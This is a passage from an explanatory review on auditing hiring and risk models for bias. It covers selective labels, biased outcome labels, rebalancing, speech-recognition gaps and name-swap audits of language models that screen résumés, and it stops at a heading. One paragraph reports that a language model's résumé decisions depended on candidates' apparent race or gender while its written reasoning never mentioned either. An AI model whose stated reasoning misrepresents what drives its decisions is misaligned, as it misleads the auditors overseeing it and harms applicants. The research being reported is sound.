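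In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper then analysed real college records from 2006 to 2008. They compared 29,734 Black students with 304,372 white students in 247 college cohorts, and 35,681 Latino students with 308,818 white students in 264 cohorts. In each cohort they predicted first-year grades from a composite of school grades and SAT scores. They fitted one equation for all students, one with a separate intercept for each group, and one with separate intercepts and slopes. They compared the equations using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that includes a penalty for extra parameters. The equation with separate intercepts and slopes scored best in every cohort.

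That is strong evidence against assuming equal slopes, but an auditor should still have some doubts. The criterion picks the better equation but doesn't show whether the difference in slopes is large enough to affect decisions, and the data come from colleges, not employers. Other psychologists, using the effect size d_Mod, still find that bias is small and mostly consists of over-prediction for minorities.

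Aguinis and Culpepper also explain why slopes might differ. One cause is that a test measures one group less reliably than another, because random error in a test flattens its slope. If true skill has a slope of 0.5 in both groups but the test's reliability is 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other, the observed slopes are 0.45 and 0.30. Another cause is that the equation omits a variable, such as extra tutoring for one group. Collecting data from more people would reveal such differences but would not remove them, whereas a more reliable test might.

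### People whose outcomes nobody knows

A college has grades only for the students it admitted. A bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, a welfare agency learns about fraud only in the cases it investigates, and the hospital has ratings only for the people it hired. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Selection bias is a broader term for data that cover only part of the population. Fawkes and colleagues found it in 85% of 14 data sets that fairness researchers often use as benchmarks.

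Psychologists have long studied one consequence, range restriction. Suppose the practical test correlates 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the hospital hired the 30% with the highest scores. Among those it hired, the correlation falls to about 0.28 because their scores vary less. If the hospital selected on the test alone and the relationship is a straight line, the slope of the prediction line stays the same, so each extra point still goes with the same gain in rating. But the model has to extrapolate to low scorers, about whom it has no evidence.

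Selective hiring distorts the results more when the hiring decisions depended on something missing from the data. Suppose that if the hospital hired every applicant, those with 50 points on the test would average a rating of 2.9 and those with 80 points would average 3.8, a true slope of 0.03 per point. But the hospital hired low scorers only when they gave a brilliant interview, and these hires average 3.5. The hired high scorers still average 3.8. If nobody recorded the interviews, the software estimates a slope of only 0.01 and gives the test too little weight.

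Many people expect a model trained on the choices of prejudiced managers to copy their prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that selective labels can have the opposite effect. For people with the same recorded predictors,

average rating of those hired = average rating of all who applied + average hidden advantage of those hired

The hidden advantage is anything the manager saw in an applicant that nobody recorded. Suppose its effect on ratings is normally distributed among applicants, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a manager hires men whose hidden advantage is above average, but hires women only if theirs is at least one standard deviation above average, the advantage averages 0.40 among hired men and 0.76 among hired women. A model trained on these employees, with sex among its predictors, over-predicts ratings by an average of 0.40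 for male applicants and 0.76 for female applicants. If the manager were more prejudiced against women, the model would favour them more.

Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It depends on accurate outcome records, which the hospital may not have. Their basic model also uses group membership as a predictor, which a hiring model is generally not allowed to do. The familiar result holds instead if the developer trains the model to predict whom managers chose, or records everyone they rejected as a failure. An auditor should therefore find out how the developer handled rejected applicants in the training data.

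An employer can also collect some of the missing outcomes. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used a Fortune 500 company's records on choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They built a conventional model that ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed, and a second model that added a bonus for uncertainty. If two applicants had the same predicted chance, the second model ranked higher the one it had less evidence about, because interviewing that person would provide more information. The researchers updated both models' training data as selection proceeded.

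| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because some of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This works only if recruiters weren't choosing on information missing from the résumés. That was plausible because recruiters saw little else, and it could be checked because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random and some screeners were stricter than others. Applicants who passed strict screeners did no better than those who passed lenient ones, which suggests that screeners weren't using such information to pick stronger applicants.

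Even without access to race, ethnicity or gender, the exploring model selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did. But its outcome measure was whether the company hired someone, so any prejudice among interviewers would affect the result. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small subset of those hired.

Many employers train models on incumbents, the people already doing the job, because their ratings are already available. Incumbents have passed an earlier selection and gained experience, and the worst performers may have left. They also have less reason than applicants to present themselves favourably on a questionnaire. Statistical corrections for range restriction exist, but they need information about the original applicants.

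Psychologists disagree about what to do when applicant data are missing. Aguinis and Culpepper recount a dispute over 119 validation studies of an American aptitude test, most of which had used existing employees. One team saw little sign of range restriction, so it did not correct the gap in test scores, and it concluded that the test over-predicted Hispanic workers' performance. Critics replied that some restriction was almost inevitable unless employers had hired at random. The team answered that the applicant data needed for a correction are typically unavailable. An employer can avoid this argument by keeping predictor data for every applicant, including those it rejects.

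### Changing the mix

A developer with 570 people from the majority and 30 from the minority can rebalance them in four ways.

Extra sampling means collecting data on more people from the minority group. It is the only one of the four methods that adds information, and it is the right one when the group is too small to study. However, it is usually the slowest and most expensive, and sampling more incumbents does not provide the missing data on rejected applicants.

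Oversampling repeats existing cases. The developer could use each of the 30 people 19 times, but the resulting 570 records would still describe only 30 people, including anything unusual about them by chance. SMOTE, a variant, creates synthetic cases by interpolating between similar real ones. Oversampling can keep the software from underweighting a pattern in the minority's data, provided the 30 cases are enough to show that pattern reliably.

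Undersampling discards cases from the majority. Here it would reduce the sample from 600 people to 60. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* rates it the weakest of these methods because it shrinks the training sample. It makes more sense for a developer who has hundreds of thousands of records and can spare many of them.

Reweighing keeps everyone but makes some people count for more when the software adds up its errors. The basic formula is

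weight = desired share of the group ÷ its share of the sample

The developer can give the two groups equal influence by weighting each person from the minority by 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10 and everyone else by 0.50 ÷ 0.95 = 0.53. This reduces precision, so an average estimated from the 600 weighted people is only about as precise as one from 114 equally weighted people. If the minority made up 30% of applicants, the developer could match that proportion with weights of 6 and 0.74. Some versions of this method also weight people by outcome, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data.

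These methods generally don't require group membership when the model scores applicants, and the review describes them as legal for that reason. They should help most when groups' slopes differ, but a single line fitted to rebalanced data is still a compromise between those slopes, as the slope of 0.30 was. Weighting can't make up for people who are missing from the training sample, such as the applicants with fewer than 60 points.

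### Experiments with the make-up of training data

The review's first author and colleagues tested rebalancing with data on 2,501 people who applied for jobs in an American service industry (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023, *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*). The employer had passed 60% of white applicants to the next stage, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants. The researchers trained models to predict these decisions from questionnaires, interview transcripts or both. They removed or added successful Black and Hispanic applicants to create training sets with impact ratios from 0.6 to 1.4. In some sets they also made the groups equal in size. They trained 9,702 models, using 11 algorithms, 14 sets of predictors and three divisions of the data, and tested them on applicants whose data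 they had not altered.

Across the experiment, removing adverse impact from the training data slightly reduced the models' adverse impact and tended to lower their accuracy. Among models that used questionnaires, raising the training ratio by 0.8 raised the models' own impact ratios by only 0.11 to 0.16. The effect was probably small partly because the models did not use race as a predictor, so the extra cases could change scores only through answers that differed between groups. The best models were right about 70% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing rejection, and the researchers warn that the effect may be even weaker in more accurate models. The review still recommends this kind of oversampling because it needs no new data and lowers accuracy only a little. An employer could reasonably try it, but shouldn't expect it to close a large gap.

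Other experiments changed only the groups' shares. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on a random part of a collection of chest X-rays, skin images or online comments, then trained it further on other cases from the same collection. They kept the number of cases in the second round fixed and raised one group's share from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. For some groups this made no difference. The chest X-ray model, for example, did equally well on older patients whether or not its further training had included any. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training had included none from that source.

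How sharply the original model's internal representation of the data separated one group from the other was a better predictor of which groups would benefit than rarity in the original data or poor initial results, neither of which was reliable. If the model represented the groups similarly, what it learned from one carried over to the other. This resembles the case of equal slopes, although the study did not include hiring data.

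Checking the data before training might avoid the effort of building a bad model. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, tested how well this works. They took five public data sets, including credit and criminal-justice records, and paired each with one or more characteristics such as age, sex or race, which gave eight cases. They trained four algorithms on each case 50 times, reshuffling the data each time, for a total of 1,600 cycles. In each cycle they calculated the gap between groups in favourable outcomes, both in the training labels and in the model's predictions.

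The two measures tended to rise and fall together when the distribution or size of the training data changed. The relationship weakened as the amount of data grew, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers changed the number of predictors, which the data-level measure doesn't include. A check before training can therefore give an early warning, but the model still needs to be tested.

Comparing success rates also doesn't test whether the sample is representative. A sample with only three women would pass if they had the same success rate as the men. Nor do equal success rates in the labels guarantee that the model will be unbiased, although Shome and colleagues argue that a model cannot be biased against a group if its training data are unbiased. In the earlier example of low, middle and high scorers, half of each group would succeed, yet a model that selected only high scorers would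 take 45% of group A and 10% of group B.

### The European duty

*Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, published in 2024, states that its authors know of no law anywhere that governs the characteristics of training data. That statement now needs qualifying, because Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Developers must consider the geographical, behavioural and functional setting, look for possible biases and identify gaps in the data. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page shows that an introductory passage of the Act extends the standard to the labels.

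The duty does not yet apply to hiring models. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amending law moved the start date for certain systems, including some used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Systems in use before then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

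Article 10 sets no minimum number of people and does not require groups of equal size. It comes closest to requiring that the sample match the applicants and the job when it refers to the people and setting for which a system is intended. The article allows a vendor to combine several data sets to meet the standard. A hospital that bought a model trained on another country's technicians would have good reason to ask how the vendor had met it.

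## Whether the outcome the model learns is fair

A model can learn something unfair even from a training sample that matches the applicants perfectly, because it is trained to predict the outcome label whether or not that label is accurate. Suppose the hospital's male and female technicians do equally good work, worth an average rating of 3.5, but supervisors rate the women 0.3 too low. A model that reproduces these ratings exactly has no error for either group, so it passes every test of accuracy and predictive bias that relies on them. The same tests would show that a model predicting the deserved average of 3.5 for both groups over-predicts women's ratings by 0.3.

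For each group,

average (prediction − true performance) = average (prediction − label) + average (label − true performance)

An audit that compares predictions with labels measures only the difference between the two. If they match exactly, the scores contain all of the label's error. Accuracy figures therefore mean little until someone has examined the label.

A label can be unfair in three ways, which call for different responses. If raters judge one group more harshly for the same work, the employer should correct the ratings. If the label is a "proxy outcome", meaning that it records something other than what the organisation cares about, the developer should choose another label. The label may also accurately record a difference caused by past disadvantage. This is called historical bias, and better measurement will not remove it.

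The same data can fit more than one of these descriptions. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon built a tool to rate résumés for technical jobs, trained on ten years of the company's hiring data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies this as historical bias because the data were accurate. The data accurately showed whom Amazon hired, but hiring decisions are only an indirect measure of who would do the job well, and prejudiced recruiters may have distorted them. An auditor has to know what a label is supposed to measure before judging whether it is accurate.

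### Ratings by supervisors and interviewers

Some rating errors affect everyone, such as halo error, in which one good quality improves a rater's opinion of all the others. Other errors depend on the person's group. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* cites studies in which applicants' race, gender, attractiveness or accent influenced their evaluations.

The clearest evidence comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers change an applicant's apparent group and keep everything else the same. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes an early one, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers job applications differing only in the applicant's name. Applicants with names such as Lakisha and Jamal received significantly fewer callbacks than those with names such as Emily and Greg.

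Presenting the same résumé under different names can test for prejudice in people who read résumés, but not in a supervisor who has spent a year with a technician, because nobody can present the same technician to that supervisor under another name. A gap between groups in supervisors' ratings might come from prejudice, from real differences in the work or from both, and the ratings alone can't show which.

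### Bail and arrest in place of reoffending

Courts want to know whether a defendant would commit another crime if released, but nobody observes every crime. According to *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, some research on the COMPAS data used release on bail as the label instead. Poor defendants may be unable to pay bail, so a model trained on this label would partly learn to predict income. It would also learn to predict judges' decisions, which were made before defendants had a chance to reoffend.

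The review takes this example from *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which makes a narrower point about bail. The paper objects that researchers describe "granted bail" as the favourable decision although many defendants cannot afford it. It mainly criticises two more common labels, re-arrest and failure to appear in court. Re-arrest depends on where police concentrate their work as well as on who offends. Failure to appear is often presented as a measure of flight, but it includes people who missed a hearing because of work, transport or scheduling problems. A text message reminder might help them, whereas a high "flight risk" score could give a judge a reason to detain them.

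*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) likewise blames the human decision to use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending. The distortion could be large. If police caught 85% of Black reoffenders but only 65% of white ones, the recorded rates of 51% and 39% in Chouldechova's analysis would both reflect a true reoffending rate of 60%.

Those catch rates are invented, but researchers can vary such assumptions systematically. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) tests how findings about the fairness of COMPAS and of a tool built on Pennsylvania sentencing data change with the assumed amount of label bias. This kind of sensitivity analysis can show how much bias would overturn a finding, though not how much bias there actually is.

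### Health cost in place of health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model excluded race and used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. The programme automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment.

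The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so the model looked fair when judged against its own label. But at the score that triggered enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

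Both results were possible because Black patients generated $1,801 less in annual costs than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons such as poor transport, competing demands from work, low trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Predicting cost accurately therefore meant underestimating Black patients' needs. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

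They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

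All three labels were defensible and all three models predicted reasonably well, but the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the last model as with the first.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same predictors and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to include such improvements in a future version.

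*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis, so a count of conditions may understate illness in the same patients whose costs were misleadingly low. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but patients still have to reach a clinic to have one.

### How much of a gap in the labels reaches the scores

The oversampling experiment on 2,501 job applicants is one of three studies in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had no data on job performance, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the employer's screening decisions. If those decisions were unfair, some loss of agreement would be an improvement.

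The questionnaire had 16 scales, and the interview had five questions. The table shows the most accurate model of each kind when it selected half of all applicants. "Equalised" means the researchers had given every group the same pass rate in the training data.

| Predictors | Training labels | Agreement with employer | Black–white impact ratio | Hispanic–white impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
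| Questionnaire | Original | 60.2% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| | Equalised | 58.7% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Interview | Original | 69.6% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| | Equalised | 69.7% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Both | Original | 70.6% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| | Equalised | 69.3% | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The employer's own ratios were 0.77 and 0.62, so the best model roughly reproduced the gaps in its labels. Removing those gaps from the training data shrank the gaps in the scores by much less, and every ratio stayed below 0.80. Even reversing the gap, to a training ratio of 1.4, raised the ratio between non-white and white applicants by only 0.10 in the model that used both kinds of predictor, and lowered agreement by 2.7 percentage points. Making the groups equal in size added about 0.01 to the ratios, and synthetic applicants worked about as well as copies of real ones.

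A later experiment found that label bias can pass into scores almost completely. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points each, which added 2b to the gap. They trained models on numerical summaries of the application documents, leaving out gender. To measure bias, they used language models to produce a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and subtracted the female version's score from the male version's. For a model that predicts its labels as well as possible,

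bias with altered labels = bias with original labels + 2b × R

R is the average difference between the two versions in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. It was 0.912, so an artificial two-point gap in the labels added about 1.8 points to the model's bias. When b was 2.5, admitting the top 20% meant admitting almost no women.

Equalising the labels may have helped the job applicants so little because their answers revealed less about race. However, the two experiments also altered the labels in different ways.

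A model can be biased even if its labels are not. With the original labels, the admissions model favoured the female versions by 0.67 points. Isley and colleagues suggest that the summaries omitted useful information related to gender. The bias almost disappeared when they gave models a broader set of predictors. They think missing information could also explain why Amazon's tool marked down résumés containing terms such as "women's", which is usually attributed to prejudiced hiring.

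One remedy for biased labels is to have a language model score applications against hundreds of criteria chosen by experts, such as coursework and work experience, and to use only those scores as predictors. This reduced group disparities and improved measures of the admitted students' quality. But the labels themselves remain biased, so bias can still enter through any criterion linked to gender.

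### Whether to close the gap

*Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* recommends minimising group gaps in the training outcome, because a model may otherwise carry an inherited disadvantage into new decisions. In another of their studies, Zhang and colleagues make the opposing argument that forcing gaps down creates predictive bias. That study concerns models trained to meet a minimum impact ratio, but the d_Mod formula implies that the objection also applies to altered labels if the original gap was real.

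The study proves that the best possible model under such a requirement ranks applicants by

expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority

The model estimates both the expected rating and the probability of belonging to the minority from the predictors, and λ is zero if the model would meet the requirement anyway. Suppose λ is 0.5. A minority applicant with an expected rating of 3.5, whose answers suggest only a 10% chance of belonging to the minority, scores 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.55. Someone with an expected rating of 3.3 and a 70% chance scores 3.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.65 and ranks higher. The requirement can therefore harm strong minority applicants whose records resemble those of the majority. In one simulation, a required ratio of 0.7 or more excluded over 20% of the minority applicants whom an unconstrained model would have selected.

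The researchers found statistically significant predictive bias in about 90% of 4,320 simulation runs and in real data from a Fortune 500 company, where the groups' performance differed by only 0.11 standard deviations. The article's remaining study presents an online tool for balancing up to three hiring goals, such as performance, retention and diversity.

The proof takes recorded performance as true, which is the point in dispute. Suppose women's ratings at the hospital average 0.3 below men's, and the model reproduces the group averages in whatever labels it receives:

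| What is true | Model trained on original labels | Model trained after removing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Women's work is equally good | Under-predicts women by 0.3 | Correct on average |
| Women's work really is 0.3 lower | Correct on average | Over-predicts women by 0.3 |

Each side is right about one row of the table. The second row applies even if worse schooling caused the difference. An employer might choose to over-predict women's performance to offset that disadvantage, but it should then defend that as a policy choice, not as a correction of faulty ratings.

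Even in the first row, oversampling is a crude fix, because it repeats the records of women whom supervisors already rated highly and does not identify the women they underrated.

### Evidence that could separate the cases

The most useful evidence is a second outcome measure that does not depend on the suspect judgement. The hospital could have experts check samples of each technician's work without knowing whose it was, then compare men and women who have the same supervisor rating. If women rated 3 make fewer errors than men rated 3, the ratings probably understate women's work.

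This result would be especially persuasive if women's average rating were lower. When ratings are unbiased but imprecise, people from the lower-performing group tend to be slightly worse than others with the same rating, so random error would produce the opposite result. The cost comparison by Obermeyer and colleagues is persuasive for the same reason. Black patients had more chronic conditions on average (1.9, against 1.2 for white patients), so imprecise counts should have made them cost more than white patients with the same count, but they cost less.

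The second measure must not share the first one's fault. If supervisors keep the error records, or give women harder samples, agreement between the two measures proves little. Error counts also omit parts of the job, such as speed and helping colleagues. If a sound second measure shows the same gap as the ratings, the difference in work is probably real, but the employer would need information about technicians' education and training to find the cause.

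Some developers try to correct labels statistically without a second measure. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that the proposed methods rely on simplifying assumptions. Bao and colleagues cite research in which enforcing fairness on labels with biased errors reduced both accuracy and fairness, measured against the true labels. An employer with only supervisors' ratings would do better to report how its conclusions change if those ratings are 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 too low for women.

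## Whether the predictors are fair

Even if the hospital corrected its supervisors' ratings, the model could still misjudge applicants because of the information it uses about them. An auditor has to ask three things about each predictor: whether the same value means the same thing in every group or the predictor has measurement bias, whether it is relevant to the job, and how far it is a proxy for group membership. The answers can differ, as four possible predictors for laboratory technicians show:

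| Predictor | Same meaning in every group? | Relevant to the job? | Reveals group membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical test with idioms in its instructions | No, it understates the skill of people who learned English late | Yes | Somewhat |
| Height | Yes | No | Yes, it is a strong clue to sex |
| Years of laboratory experience | Roughly | Yes | Somewhat, it rises with age |
| Last digit of phone number | Yes | No | No |

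Height can be measured equally well for everyone, so it would pass any test of accuracy, but it would let a model favour men if the ratings favoured them. The phone digit is harmless but useless. Experience is harder to judge because it is relevant but also carries information about age.

### Contamination and deficiency

A measure is contaminated when something irrelevant affects it, and deficient when it leaves out something relevant. Automatically scored interviews can have both faults. Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) describes tools that transcribe applicants' recorded answers to set questions and compare the text with interviews of successful current employees. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* points out that a structured interview is supposed to assess what people say. Scoring their tone of voice or facial expressions would therefore contaminate the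 measure, and ignoring their words would make it deficient.

Neither fault necessarily disadvantages a group. If poor lighting changes scores at random, they become less accurate for everyone. But suppose the software awards up to 10 points for looking at the camera, and autistic applicants average 2 of these points while others average 6. Autistic applicants then average 4 points less for equally good answers. Deficiency can also disadvantage a group. Software that only counts technical terms would miss a sound explanation in plain words, which would lower the scores of any group whose training used fewer of those terms.

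Some measures may contain no relevant information. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, object to tools that infer trustworthiness from facial expressions, because the supposed link lacks scientific support. Such a tool might still select men and women at equal rates, and it would then pass an audit that checked only selection rates.

Scoring the words in candidates' answers has a better record. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, 2023) presents six projects from real organisations and concludes that machine learning can score written and spoken answers as accurately as human judges, with little or no adverse impact. Matching human judges has limited value if the judges are biased. The software also needs an accurate transcript to score spoken answers.

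### Errors in speech recognition

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words omitted + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

In 2020, Stanford researchers tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), all five systems made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers. The gap was just as large when speakers said identical phrases. As *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) explains, this pointed to how the systems processed sound rather than to differences in vocabulary or grammar.

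Newer speech recognition systems are still less accurate for some groups of speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine models, and all nine had their highest word error rate for Black speakers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* summarises studies that found OpenAI's Whisper more accurate for North American accents than for British or Australian ones, and for native than for non-native speakers. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested two models that transcribe individual speech sounds. One had an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher for Black than for white speakers, while the other showed no significant difference. Error rates were similar for men and women. These studies used different recordings and models, so they can't show whether the gap has shrunk since 2020.

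*Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem in automatically scored job interviews, where a transcription error is harmful only if it changes the score. Omitting an "um" doesn't affect a score based on the number of relevant terms. But if two applicants each use ten such terms, and the transcripts miss 19% of one applicant's and 35% of the other's, the software counts 8.1 and 6.5 terms on average.

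### Testing a predictor

An auditor can measure how much transcription affects interview scores as follows:

1. Sample recordings from each group and have people transcribe them carefully.
2. Calculate the software's word error rate for each group against those transcripts.
3. Have speakers from each group read the same passage aloud and repeat the calculation, which separates pronunciation from choice of words.
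4. Run the scoring model on both the human and the software transcript of each interview, and compare the scores.

If using the software's transcripts instead of human ones lowers white applicants' scores by 1 point and Black applicants' by 4, the software has put Black applicants at a 3-point disadvantage. This comparison can't detect mistakes that the human transcribers also make, or show whether the answers are relevant to the job.

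Many predictors have no equivalent of a careful transcript to check them against, because nobody can look up a technician's true skill. In these cases, psychologists test for differential item functioning by comparing how people from different groups with the same total score answer each question. Suppose that among applicants with 15 correct answers out of 20, 80% of native English speakers and 60% of late learners got question 7 right. The odds of a correct answer are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for native speakers and 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 for late learners, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. The auditor repeats this at each total score, combines the results and reads the question to look for a cause, such as an idiom.

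The method misses any fault that affects all the questions equally. If every question contains an idiom, late learners' total scores are also too low, and matching people on those totals hides the bias. The method also needs many people from each group, and it works better for a test with separate questions than for a single score computed from video.

To look for proxies, an auditor can train a second model to predict group membership from the predictors, then test it on people it was not trained on. Checking predictors one at a time is not enough, because weak clues add up. If 60% of women and 40% of men share some trait, a guess at someone's sex based on that trait is right 60% of the time. With 25 such traits, unrelated to one another within each sex, a guess based on the majority of them is right 85% of the time.

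If an auditor can predict group membership from the predictors, the predictors contain information about membership, but the selection model does not necessarily use it. If the auditor fails, the predictors may still contain that information, because a better method might succeed. The auditor cannot run this test for a group whose membership nobody has recorded.

Checking relevance requires a job analysis, in which experts list the job's tasks, work out what knowledge and skills each task requires, and judge which predictors measure them. Koenig reports that machine learning can speed this up by deriving the requirements from job descriptions, although if a description includes an unnecessary degree requirement, the derived requirements would include it too. Sloane and colleagues suggest asking developers what they assume about the link between an applicant's data and the employer's goal.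 They examined Humantic, a product that builds personality profiles from résumés, LinkedIn and Twitter, and found that it relies on the assumption that personality is a good predictor of job fit. The employer can then ask for evidence for this assumption.

A job analysis cannot show whether a test measures a relevant skill equally well in every group. Experts may also mistake the current workforce's habits for job requirements.

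### When the predictor is a whole résumé

Language models can score a résumé directly, without a list of predictors for experts to assess. The individual numbers inside the model usually have no meaning that experts could judge as relevant or irrelevant. Auditors instead change one thing in the résumé and see whether the result changes. Most often they change the name, as in the correspondence experiments with human recruiters.

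*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on fictitious candidates for 6,006 real American job postings. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of candidates and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with 108 large American companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, whereas ten of the twelve newer models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

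These results suggest that the direction of bias has changed, but only one model represents the earlier period. Small details of an audit can also affect its results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one that found neither.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show that a model's bias can depend heavily on its instructions. They gave models real résumés from information technology, varied the signals of race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with simple instructions. When they added a description of Meta and its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often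 than white ones. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10%. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, yet its written reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor should therefore test the exact instructions the employer uses and not rely on the model's explanations.

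More recent models did better in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026). Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues added names, or explicit statements of gender, ethnicity or origin, to 572 real CVs from 11 occupations. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on the scores or rankings from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. JEV, a model that returns a decision without generating text, showed statistically significant effects, but the largest was 0.37 points out of 100.

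However, the GPT-6 models were inconsistent. When the researchers reran them on unchanged CVs, GPT-6 Luna dropped an average of 30% of its usual top five candidates, and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped 18%. Auditors who run each CV only once could mistake this noise for bias, or miss a real bias because of it.

Names can also make results less consistent without favouring any group. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four older models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the sentence evaluating the applicant's fit for the job varied with the name, mostly in a small share of extreme cases. In simulated hiring decisions, these differences made outcomes less stable but did not consistently harm one group. Comparing group averages would miss this instability, even though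 an applicant could lose a job because of it.

A single comparison can also make a model look more biased than it is. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the model Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. This seven-point gap is large, but it is one of 45 possible comparisons among ten groups of names, for one résumé and one model.

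A model that ignores names may still be poor at judging qualifications. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on generated pairs of résumés in which one had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time, but many of the models were less reliable. When the two candidates were equally qualified, the models often chose one when they should have declined to choose.

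Ul Haq and colleagues used 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions already labelled as suitable or unsuitable matches. If one suitable and one unsuitable pair were picked at random, the two GPT-6 models would score the suitable one higher only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the labels might explain part of this, but the models' even-handed treatment of names is not very reassuring if their scores predict suitability so poorly.

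### What a name swap misses

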